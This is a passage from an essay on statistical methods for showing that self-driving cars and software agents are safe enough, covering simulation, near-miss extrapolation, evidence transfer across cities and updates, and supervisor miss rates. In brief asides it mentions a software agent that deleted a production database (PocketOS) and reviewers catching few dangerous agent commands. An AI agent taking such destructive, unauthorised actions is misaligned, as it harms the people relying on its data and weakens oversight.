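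Scenario testing makes more selective use of either tool. The tester lists the situations that the car will meet, estimates how often each arises, runs the car through many versions of each, and adds up the expected failures. For one situation, the calculation is

failure rate = (how often the situation arises) × (probability of failure when it does).

Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the car once every 1,000 miles, and the car hits one such cyclist in 100,000. That makes one collision per 100 million miles. Showing on the road that the rate is no higher would take about 300 million miles without such a collision. Showing in a simulator that the car hits at most one cyclist in 100,000 would take only about 300,000 encounters without a collision. Both numbers are uncertain, so a rigorous tester would establish each with 97.5% confidence, which gives at least 95% confidence in their product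 and raises the number of simulated encounters to about 370,000.

The saving depends on a complete list, because a situation that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Researchers can estimate how much of real driving a list covers, but the review found no accepted threshold for how much is enough. Collecting more data may not complete the list if the collection keeps missing certain conditions. Testers also assume that a car that copes with a cyclist at 10 and 12 miles an hour will cope at 11, but studies have shown that this kind of assumption does not always hold. According to the review, some dependence on road testing is therefore likely to remain.

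### Making rare events common

Most simulated miles are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events far more frequent in the simulator than in real life, then corrects the results for the difference. Suppose that a driver runs a red light at one crossing in 10,000, and that the simulator raises this to one in two. Each crash with such a driver then counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, the natural frequency divided by the artificial one. If 1,000 simulated crossings produce 20 such crashes, the estimate is 20/5,000 crashes per 1,000 crossings, or four per million. At the natural frequency, the simulator would need about five million crossings to produce 20 such crashes.

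A University of Michigan team took this approach much further in 2023. According to Mcity, the university's vehicle test facility, the team removed the long uneventful stretches from the driving data and kept the moments that demanded action. It used these moments to train the simulated vehicles around the car under test, so that dangerous encounters came up more often. The team also tested a real automated car in simulated traffic on test tracks. The tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

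This speed requires a more accurate simulator. If drivers run red lights twice as often as the tester believes, the estimated crash rate from that cause is half what it should be, however many crossings the tester simulates. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), which develops the approach into a test for outside examiners, requires both ordinary driving behaviour and the frequency of dangerous events to match real traffic. Dangerous events are too rare in driving data to measure their frequency directly. The method therefore adjusts the frequency of human errors in the simulator until the simulation reproduces the known mix of crashes, assuming that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes it causes. This assumption is plausible for errors by a single driver, but less so for crashes that require two people to make a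 mistake together.

The companion study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tried the test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and at Mcity's track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The study also found dangerous situations that nobody had known to be a problem for this software. The test clearly works for rejecting a bad system and finding out why it is bad, but a few days of ordinary driving would also have exposed a car that crashes about every 330 miles. Using the test to approve a car that crashes less often than people do is much harder, because errors in the assumed frequencies could then be larger than the crash rate the examiner wants to measure.

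Such results can still raise θ, after a discount for the chance that the simulator is wrong. Suppose a simulation gives 95% confidence that the car meets its goal, and the assessor is 80% sure that the simulator is accurate enough for this purpose. An assessor who gives no credit to an inaccurate simulator gets θ = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With Zhao and colleagues' goal, the human-level claim then requires 166 million fatality-free miles, over 100 million fewer than the classical figure. Running the simulator for longer would hardly lower that number, because most of the remaining doubt is about the simulator's accuracy.

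### Extrapolating from near misses

Cars on real roads have many more near misses than collisions. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, can use data on near misses to estimate how often collisions will happen, without a simulator. It is also used to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record.

The analyst first needs a measure of closeness. A common one is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind a truck and gaining on it by 10 metres a second has two seconds. The analyst notes the smallest value in each encounter, keeps the encounters below some threshold, such as one second, and fits a curve to how quickly they thin out as the time gets shorter. Extending the curve to zero gives the share of near misses that should end in a collision:

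share = (1 + ξd/σ)^(-1/ξ).

Here d is the distance from the threshold to a collision, one second in this case. The scale σ sets how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to a collision, and the shape ξ determines whether the tail of the curve is long or ends abruptly. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(-d/σ). Multiplying the share by the number of near misses per mile gives a collision rate.

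The method's weak point is that it extends the curve beyond the data, where a small error in σ can greatly change the predicted number of collisions. If a car has 1,000 near misses in a million miles, ξ is zero and σ is 0.10 seconds, the formula predicts 0.045 collisions per million miles. If σ is really 0.12 seconds, or 20% higher, the prediction is 0.24, about five times as many.

The method has nevertheless done fairly well in comparisons with real crashes. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson) applied it to a field test of 250,000 kilometres (about 155,000 miles), far less than it would take to count enough collisions directly. The estimates were reasonable compared with statistics for rear-end crashes. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues at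 Volvo, 2026) used field data to estimate the average time between failures, with a margin of error. It measured closeness to a collision by how hard a car would have to brake to avoid hitting something.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) used simulated near misses to predict the number of crashes at five junctions in Leeds, England. Liu, Prato and Markkula simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, with drivers whose behaviour a model had learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They fitted a separate curve to each simulated hour and averaged the results, which put the predicted number of crashes within the plausible range at all five junctions. Fitting one curve to the pooled hours put three of the five predictions in range. The ranges were wide because the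 junctions had so few crashes. At one of them, anything from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year would have counted as correct. An older simulator, whose drivers follow fixed rules, gave no usable predictions at any junction.

The Leeds researchers also counted crashes in the learned simulation, but these were useless for estimating real crash rates. At a junction with 2.67 real crashes a year, the simulation implied 47,304 a year. At three other junctions, there were real crashes but no simulated ones. The training data contained many near misses but almost no crashes, so the model learned to reproduce how people get into trouble and recover, but not how they fail to recover. Near misses from such a simulator are therefore more trustworthy than its crashes as support for θ.

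Results also vary with the measure of closeness. Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of measure significantly changes the conclusions drawn from the same data. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no measure is valid for every kind of encounter. Simple time to collision suits one car following another, but the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it works better for crossing traffic and pedestrians. An analyst who tries several measures and reports the most flattering one can make a car look safer than it is, so analysts should choose the measure before they see the results.

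The extrapolation also assumes that collisions are near misses that went slightly further. That is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes late, because it will often brake a little late before it brakes much too late. The assumption fails for a car that does not detect stationary trucks, which may pass thousands of them in other lanes without a close call and then hit one at full speed. The deletion at PocketOS may have been a similar case, since deleting a database has no obvious near miss. Near misses are therefore most informative about failures that come in degrees, and an assessor needs other evidence about sudden ones.

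### What the log leaves out

All these methods eventually rely on a record of real operation, so what that record contains matters. A log may show that a system failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad find that this missing detail can make a deliberately cautious assessment too optimistic when it uses conservative Bayesian inference.

One example is a monitor inside a driverless car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. It fails if it intervenes when there is no danger (a false alarm) or allows something dangerous (a miss). In an invented set of 50,000 decisions on dry city streets by day, the monitor makes two false alarms and two misses. A detailed log would record the two types of error separately, while a coarse one would combine them as four failures.

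Even the detailed log takes work to produce. People can observe the outcome of a manoeuvre that the monitor allows, but when the monitor intervenes, for example by braking, a safe outcome does not show that the intervention was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, which brings back some of the uncertainty of simulation.

Salako and Muhammad's assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a bound on its failure rate. Until the monitor fails, there is nothing to classify, so the assessor reaches the same result with a detailed log as with a coarse one. Then, after about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor makes its first mistake. To get back to 95%, the assessor needs about 10 billion further correct decisions with the coarse log, but about 10 trillion with the detailed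 log. The 10 trillion figure assumes that the assessor can set a minimum rate for each type of failure, here one in a million billion. An assessor who can set a minimum only for the total failure rate never gets back to 95%, however long the monitor runs without another mistake.

Suppose 3,000 cars run day and night and each monitor makes ten decisions a second. The first 900 billion decisions take about a year. Recovering from the mistake then takes four days with the coarse log and more than ten years with the detailed one.

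The reason is the same as for the death in the driving record. Suppose the mistake was a miss. With the coarse log, a sceptic can consider only how likely one failure would be from a monitor that meets its goal, and after 900 billion decisions one failure would not be surprising. With the detailed log, the sceptic can imagine a monitor that meets its goal but whose failures are nearly all false alarms. A miss from that monitor would be very unlikely, so the miss becomes strong evidence that the monitor does not meet its goal. If no minimum is set for the probability of a miss, the sceptic can imagine a monitor that meets its goal and never misses, and a single miss permanently rules that monitor out.

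These are worst cases, and few engineers would expect a monitor to be so lopsided. The ten years reflect how much doubt the evidence allows, and an assessor with evidence about how often such monitors usually miss could remove much of that doubt. The assessor with the coarse log avoids the doubt only because the log omits the detail that would reveal it. A company could therefore support a stronger claim by recording less, so regulators have good reason to specify the log's contents in advance.

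When existing logs don't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad have the assessor work out the result for every possible combination of types and use the lowest. Two failures of unknown type, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. This keeps the assessment conservative, but it still needs a lower limit for each type, or the lowest result will be zero. Their analysis doesn't cover other flaws in real logs, such as wrongly labelled failures and unrecorded near misses, and it doesn't convert failures per decision into accidents per mile.

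If a software agent's log contains 20 entries reading "task failed", the agent may have stopped and asked for help all 20 times, or it may have stopped 19 times and deleted something once. What the agent did is easy to record at the time and may be impossible to reconstruct later.

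## Why a record from one setting may not hold in another

Even a carefully kept log covers only the conditions the system has worked in. A software agent with a good record at a firm where logins almost never fail may do much worse at one where passwords expire every month.

### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Adding up the scenario tester's product, frequency times probability of failure, over all types of situation gives the overall failure rate, which Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, write in the form

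failure rate = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + ... + tₙqₙ.

Here t is the share of exposure that falls in each type, and q is the probability that the system fails in that type. The setting determines the t values, and the system determines the q values.

Suppose a car has a serious failure once every 10 million miles on ordinary roads and once every 100,000 miles on ice. In a mild city, where 0.1% of miles are icy, it would average about 1.1 serious failures per 10 million miles. In a colder city, where 5% are icy, the same car would average 5.95, more than five times as many.

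The record from the mild city might not show this. Suppose another car, whose failure rates nobody knows, has driven 30 million miles there without a failure. By the 3/p rule, that record supports a claim of at most one failure in 10 million miles. But only 30,000 of those miles were icy, so the car could fail once every 10,000 icy miles and still fit the record, provided it almost never failed on the other miles. In the colder city, such a car would fail once every 200,000 miles, a rate 50 times the bound.

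The factor is 50 because ice is 50 times as common in the colder city. In general, the bound for a new setting is the old bound multiplied by the largest factor by which any type of situation has become more common. If a type never occurred in the old setting, the old record gives no bound at all for the new one. Variety therefore matters as much as distance. Another 30,000 clean miles, all on ice, would improve the worst case for the colder city as much as another 30 million in the mild one.

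The mix of situations can also change suddenly in a city where the cars already drive. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* recounts how a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars in December 2025, although the company had claimed 100 million driverless miles by the previous July. A car that meets one dark traffic light can stop and wait for a remote helper, but when all the lights in a district go out, dozens of cars may need the same helper at once.

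### Driving in an unfamiliar place

The calculation so far assumes that the car handles ice equally well in both cities. That may not be true if its software learned to drive from recordings, because it may have learned details of the recorded streets along with general driving skills.

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIMv1, a benchmark that scores the paths driving models plan for recorded street scenes. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene. They then compared models trained on the usual split of the data with models trained on a new split that kept whole districts out of training. They tested both groups on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, though the models trained on the usual split had often seen the same place on another drive.

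Three driving models that use cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when training had not made them familiar with the test locations. A crude model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. Most of the loss came from plans that failed completely and scored zero. These rose from 5.4% to 10.6% of scenes for one model and from 2.7% to 5.5% for another. The model with the largest loss lost 6.9 points in places where a drive in the usual training data had passed, and 0.7 elsewhere. Models trained in the usual way also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see, which is hard to explain except by memory.

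When Poh and colleagues left all of Pittsburgh out of training, two of the models scored about 11 points lower there, but less than one point lower in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier left out Pittsburgh and found no drop, but they tested on scenes that a computer had partly redrawn. Poh and colleagues did not test whether the drop they found also appears in redrawn scenes.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a driving model in Singapore after training it only on data from Boston. The model's planned paths led to a collision in 0.01% of cases in Boston and in 0.10% to 0.51% of cases in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. A method that adjusts the model as it drives lowered the Singapore rates somewhat, in one district from 0.45% to 0.25%.

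These research models were not used to drive a car. Robotaxi companies also drive with supervisors in a new city before removing them, so we can probably learn little about a commercial fleet from the size of the drop. But a company that tests its car on streets where the software trained still cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memory of those streets.

### Situations nobody has seen yet

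In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars to show why unseen situations are a problem. Each car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Each drives a billion test miles, and engineers fix the cause of every surprise they see.

Two self-driving cars could each meet a surprise about once every million miles in a billion-mile test, yet differ greatly in how much repairs improve them. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each of which occurs about once in 100 million miles. Each occurs about ten times during the test, so if the repairs work, the car ends up almost free of surprises. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each of which occurs about once in 100 billion miles. It also meets about 1,000 surprises during the test, but nearly all of them are different, and the engineers have dealt with only 1% of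 the possible causes. After about 1,000 repairs, this car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning that many events are each very rare but together are not rare. Whether traffic follows this pattern is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after the term on one of the slides. A few months earlier, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman had argued that if the tail is heavy, repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures may never make it safe enough. The car would also have to detect when it had met something unfamiliar, and stay safe while it determined how to respond.

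One reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary things can combine in many ways. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give over a million combinations. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if the person is a road worker holding the sign up, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The training data will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this arrangement.

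The difference between Koopman's two cars shows up in how often surprises repeat. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised, turns this into a number:

share of future observations that will be of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (all observations).

If one observation is removed from the record at random, its type will be missing from the rest of the record only if that type occurred exactly once. The chance of this is the number of types seen once divided by the number of observations, and the next observation should be about as likely to be of a new type. For Koopman's first car, almost no surprises occur only once, so the estimate is close to zero. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises occur once, so about 99% of future surprises will be new.

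The same formula works for everyday encounters. If a car logs 10,000 encounters and 150 types appear exactly once, about 1.5% of its future encounters should be of a type not in the log. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the estimate is nearly unbiased, with a mean squared error of at most about 0.62/n for large n. With 10,000 encounters, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish 1.5% from 10%, but not to show that encounters of a new type are as rare as one in a million.

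Software testers use the Good-Turing estimate too. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any causes an error. A first error would count as a new type, so *STADS* (2018) uses the estimate as an upper bound on the risk of an undiscovered error when the tool has found none. The bound covers only inputs that the tool can generate.

The estimate measures how often new encounters occur, not how dangerous they are. If 1.5% of encounters are new and the car fails in one new encounter in 1,000, new encounters alone cause a failure about every 67,000 encounters. If it fails in one in a million, they hardly matter. A car that recognises an odd scene and stops will rarely fail in new encounters, but Koopman points out that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases. The formula also assumes that observations are independent and that future ones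 come from the same mix as past ones. A log from Phoenix can therefore be used to estimate how often the car will meet something new in Phoenix, but not in Denver.

Even within one city, whether a situation counts as new depends on how finely situations are classified. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving in several ways. With coarse classes, the first 12,233 segments included every class. With finer ones, all 113,767 segments covered only 48% of the relevant classes, and 15 classes accounted for three quarters of the driving. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) tried a similar analysis on data from wearable motion sensors and on 275 hospital admissions. When conditions were defined finely, about 95% of expected use fell under conditions with fewer than five examples in the data.

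Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, calculated how many motorway scenarios a company must collect to be 95% sure that it has not missed a type that makes up one scenario in 1,000. A list of 64 types required 3,853 scenarios, while a list of 253 required 35,773 because it included rarer types that also had to appear in the data. For a missing type that makes up one scenario in 100,000, every list required about 300,000, as the 3/p rule suggests. They found no reliable way to choose the number of types, so a company that chooses it after seeing the data can make its coverage look nearly complete.

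### What 69 million miles are worth in another city

According to Salako and colleagues, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, so any change means starting again from zero. They think this is too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. The old record still provides some evidence, though it is hard to say how much.

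Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to two settings. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death. If an assessor was already 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal, then under their one-setting theorem those miles are just enough for 95% confidence that the car is no deadlier than human drivers in city A. For city B, the assessor adds one number, φ, the probability that the car's death rate in B is no higher than in A.

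The worst-case prior now puts all its probability on three possibilities:

- The car meets its goal in both cities, with probability θ + φ - 1.
- It is slightly too dangerous in both, with probability 1 - θ.
- It is nearly perfect in A but slightly too dangerous in B, with probability 1 - φ.

After n_A clean miles in A and n_B in B, the weights of these possibilities are

g = (θ + φ - 1)(1 - ε)^(n_A + n_B),
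b = (1 - θ)(1 - p)^(n_A + n_B),
c = (1 - φ)(1 - p_l)^n_A (1 - p)^n_B,

and the confidence that the car is safe enough in B is at least g/(g + b + c). If φ is no higher than 1 - θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero. Clean miles in A make it less likely that the car is too dangerous in both cities. They do nothing against the possibility that it is excellent in A and bad in B, which only miles in B can make less likely.

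For θ = 0.9, the table gives the clean miles the formula requires in city B for 95% confidence that the car matches human drivers.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | With no driving in A | After 69 million clean miles in A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | none |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as about 170 million. The record from A replaces 60 million miles of driving in B at 99%, but only 17 million at 80%.

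The 80% case seems paradoxical. The car needed 69 million miles to prove itself in city A, where it started with no record. It needs two and a half times as many in city B, even though its record in A is perfect and B is probably no worse. An assessor might be tempted to discard that record and treat B as a new city.

But the assessor began with 90% confidence that the car met its goal in city A. For city B, there is only the indirect argument that the car probably met its goal in A and that B is probably no worse, which in the worst case leaves 70% confidence. Treating B as a new city would bring the requirement down to 69 million only if the assessor could justify 90% confidence for B directly. The 90% for A also applies to B if it rests on an emergency braking system that works the same way everywhere, but not if it rests on simulations of A's streets.

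The theorem also implies that a longer clean record in A can increase the driving required in B. With φ at 80%, the requirement for B falls until A's record reaches about 360 million clean miles. It is then about 161 million miles, and further clean miles in A raise it without limit. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" stage. A car that merely meets its goal will eventually kill someone, so a long enough clean record favours the possibility that the car is nearly perfect in A. Under the worst prior, a car that is nearly perfect in A is too dangerous in B. With φ at 99%, the effect hardly matters in practice, because about 93 million clean miles in A remove the need for any driving in B, and the need returns only after some 14 billion.

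### Reasons to think a new setting is no worse

The conclusion therefore depends on φ, and the weighted sum shows what could justify a high value. If the system is the same in both settings and each situation in which it often fails is less common in B than in A, its failure rate must be lower in B. Salako and colleagues suggest arranging this by testing in conditions where difficult situations are more common than they will be in real use. The argument fails if the testers are wrong about which situations are difficult.

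Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through an invented example in which the season changes but the city does not. Adverse scenarios, such as rain and poor visibility, make up 14% of driving in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer, so they set φ at 90%. They also assume, for each season, 80% prior confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They then ask how confident one can be that its failure rate in summer is at most one in 1,000.

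In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 from winter raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds less and less. A ratio of about eight to one is poor when the car and streets are the same and the weather is easier. This is a worst-case figure that would change under other assumptions, but a company that moves from Phoenix to Denver has a weaker case for relying on its earlier record, because snow becomes more common. Choosing a φ of 90% based on the 14% and 9% figures is also a judgment. Summer may bring more cyclists, and a car that handles cyclists badly could do worse then even if it rains very little.

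### What a new software version inherits

The same theorem applies if A is the old version of the software and B is the new one. Koopman (2025), in a mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, suggested that updates may be weekly. If so, almost all the confidence in each version would have to come from earlier versions, even for a fleet that drives four million miles a week.

Small doubts about each update also add up. If each weekly update has a 99% chance of doing no harm, independently of the others, the chance that all 52 updates in a year are harmless is 59%. Later improvements may make up for a harmful update, so the car may still be safer at the end of the year. But an assessor who treats the whole year's miles as one record is assuming much more than 99% confidence in each update.

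Salako and colleagues list several grounds for believing that a new version is no worse than the old one, including that its developers used better methods or removed known defects. If they removed defects, the assessor should look at how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse. Koopman doubts that such repairs always work when the system is a trained model. After the trouble with school buses, a school district tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for them, but this failed. Koopman speculates that bad behavior is hard to remove from software that learns the whole driving task at once.

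An old version's record is most likely to hold for a new version that only adds an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only prevent accidents, the new version will handle every situation the old one did. Some doubt remains, because an added part can cause new problems, such as braking hard for no reason.

A monitor that works well with one version of the driving software may work less well with the next. Suppose the old software makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and the monitor stops 95 of them, leaving five. New software makes only 50 over the same distance, but they are of a less familiar kind, and the monitor stops 40. Ten errors now get through, so the car is twice as dangerous even though its software makes half as many errors. Evidence for φ should therefore come from tests of the whole car, with both versions of the software facing the same situations.

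Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that the form of the argument matters as well as its strength. An assessor may know only that systems built by a newer method are usually no worse than systems built by an older one. If the old system then turns out to be extraordinarily good, it was probably an exception, and its replacement may well be worse. A good record for the old system can therefore count against the new one. But if the new system is the old one with a protective change, the assessor can believe that it is probably no worse, however good the old one turns out to be. They call this unconditional improvement, and under it, more safe operation of the old system always strengthens the case for the new one.

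When φ, the confidence that the update did no harm, is higher than the prior confidence θ, even an endless clean record for the old version cannot raise confidence in the new one above φ before the new one has run. The new version must then meet the same requirement as in the one-setting theorem, with φ in place of θ. An assessor who is 90% sure that the update did no harm still needs 69 million clean miles with the new version to reach 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. An assessor who is 95% sure needs none, so evidence about the update can count for more than tens of millions of miles.

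This kind of argument could reasonably apply to a software agent that gains a rule blocking deletion of production data, since the rest of the agent is unchanged. An agent switched to a different language model is closer to a replacement built by a newer method, even if the company sells it under the same name.

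## What a supervised record says about working alone

Removing the supervisor changes a system, as a software update does. An update may make the system better or worse, but removing a person who prevents accidents usually makes harm more likely. A company that has always run its cars with safety drivers, or its agents with someone approving their commands, has a record of how the machine and the person perform together. To predict how the machine will perform alone, the company has to work out how much of that record is due to the person.

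### How much a supervisor hides

Let r be the rate of failures that will cause harm unless somebody steps in, and let m be the share of those failures that the supervisor misses. The harm in the record is then

observed harm rate = r × m.

With nobody supervising, m is 1 and the harm rate is simply r. Removing the supervisor therefore multiplies the harm by 1/m.

Suppose a safety driver misses 1% of a car's dangerous failures, and the record shows one serious crash per 100 million miles. Without the driver, the car would have one per million miles, a hundred times as many. Now suppose a person reviewing a software agent's commands catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, a figure from an experiment by Anthropic. That reviewer misses 86.4%, so removing them would raise the rate of harm by only 16%. With a poor supervisor, the record is a better guide to how the machine would do alone, but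 more harm occurs while the company collects it.

The same adjustment applies to a record without failures. An agent needs 598 clean runs without a reviewer, or 692 with this reviewer, to show that it fails in at most 0.5% of jobs. A car needs 275 million fatality-free miles driving alone to show that it matches the human death rate, or 27.5 billion with a safety driver who misses 1% of its failures.

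When m is small, even a little uncertainty about it makes the unsupervised crash rate very uncertain. If an assessor knows only that the safety driver misses between 0.5% and 5% of dangerous failures, the car with one crash per 100 million supervised miles might crash without the driver as often as once in 500,000 miles or as rarely as once in five million.

The value of m also differs between kinds of failure. It is close to 1 for collisions that develop in half a second, so the supervised record already shows roughly how often they would happen without the driver.

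### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

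The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had designed the car to delay braking for one second without alerting the operator. It had also designed the car not to brake hard if doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber was relying on the operator to step in, and it had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which might have prevented the collision.

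The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. The last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Even an attentive operator might still have reacted too late, since the average takeover in the studies that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled took 2.72 seconds.

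Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. Operators said they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Their training prepared them for this, so they had probably been making up for what the software could not do. Uber had also recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Nobody could have learned from these figures that the software had no way to anticipate a jaywalker.

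The supervision was also weaker than it looked. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the video. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

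The formula assumes that the software is the same with and without a supervisor, which was doubtful in this case. Uber had left some braking to the operator. A version designed to drive alone would have needed to brake differently, so the supervised miles would have been evidence about an earlier version.

### How well people watch

Using a phone broke Uber's rules, but attention also fades in people who follow the rules. Researchers have studied this since Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s and 1950s, which followed work on radar operators. According to *Underload on the Road*, people's ability to spot rare signals declines mostly in the first 15 minutes of a task and then levels off. The decline is more likely when the signals are rare and the task demands little, as when someone watches a car that drives well. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*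 describes a comparison of four car models in which drivers lost more vigilance with partial automation than when driving by hand, though the size of the effect varied by car.

Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes before the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. All 21 had high trust in the car. They apparently saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

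These experiments make a miss rate of 1% look optimistic for sudden, rare failures, and suggest that m rises as the machine improves. They do not give a value of m for trained safety drivers on public roads, who may do better than the people on the test track. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites evidence that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. Koopman and Osyk (2019) therefore argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a safety case for road testing must consider how well supervisors perform given the failures they can expect.

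Suppose that a car has 1,000 dangerous failures in a million miles and its driver misses 1% of them, which leads to ten accidents. Engineers then reduce the failures to 100, but the driver, who now has little to do, misses 20% of them. The supervised car has 20 accidents, twice as many as before, even though its software fails a tenth as often. Removing the driver would have multiplied accidents by 100 before the improvement, but would multiply them by five after it.

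### Counting takeovers

Because m is so hard to know, a company can try counting the failures that the driver caught. Each ended in a disengagement, which is when control passes from the automated system to a human driver. A disengagement can begin when the software detects a fault or a situation it cannot handle, or when the driver sees a problem that the software has not detected. If every disengagement had prevented an accident, adding disengagements to accidents would give r.

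Most disengagements do not prevent a crash. A driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because an unfamiliar traffic situation makes them nervous. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the lowest rate reported by any company in California in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles. American cars in general had about 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018. If one in five of that company's disengagements had prevented a crash, its cars would have crashed at least three times as often without supervision as American cars in general. If one in 1,000 had, removing the supervision would have added less than a tenth of a crash per million miles.

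California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report disengagements every year from 2014. In the last full reporting year, which ended in November 2025, they drove more than nine million test miles. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. The reports left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and all driving under the permits required for commercial service.

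*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies also choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies. A company that tests in a crowded city centre will probably have more takeovers than one in a quiet suburb, even with identical software. Some companies leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary, and a company can change the threshold at which its software hands over control.

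*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) says the reporting rule was too imprecise to produce uniform reports. Sources also disagree about what the rule covered. Waymo wrote in 2020 that California's definition covered only certain safety-relevant disengagements, while the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

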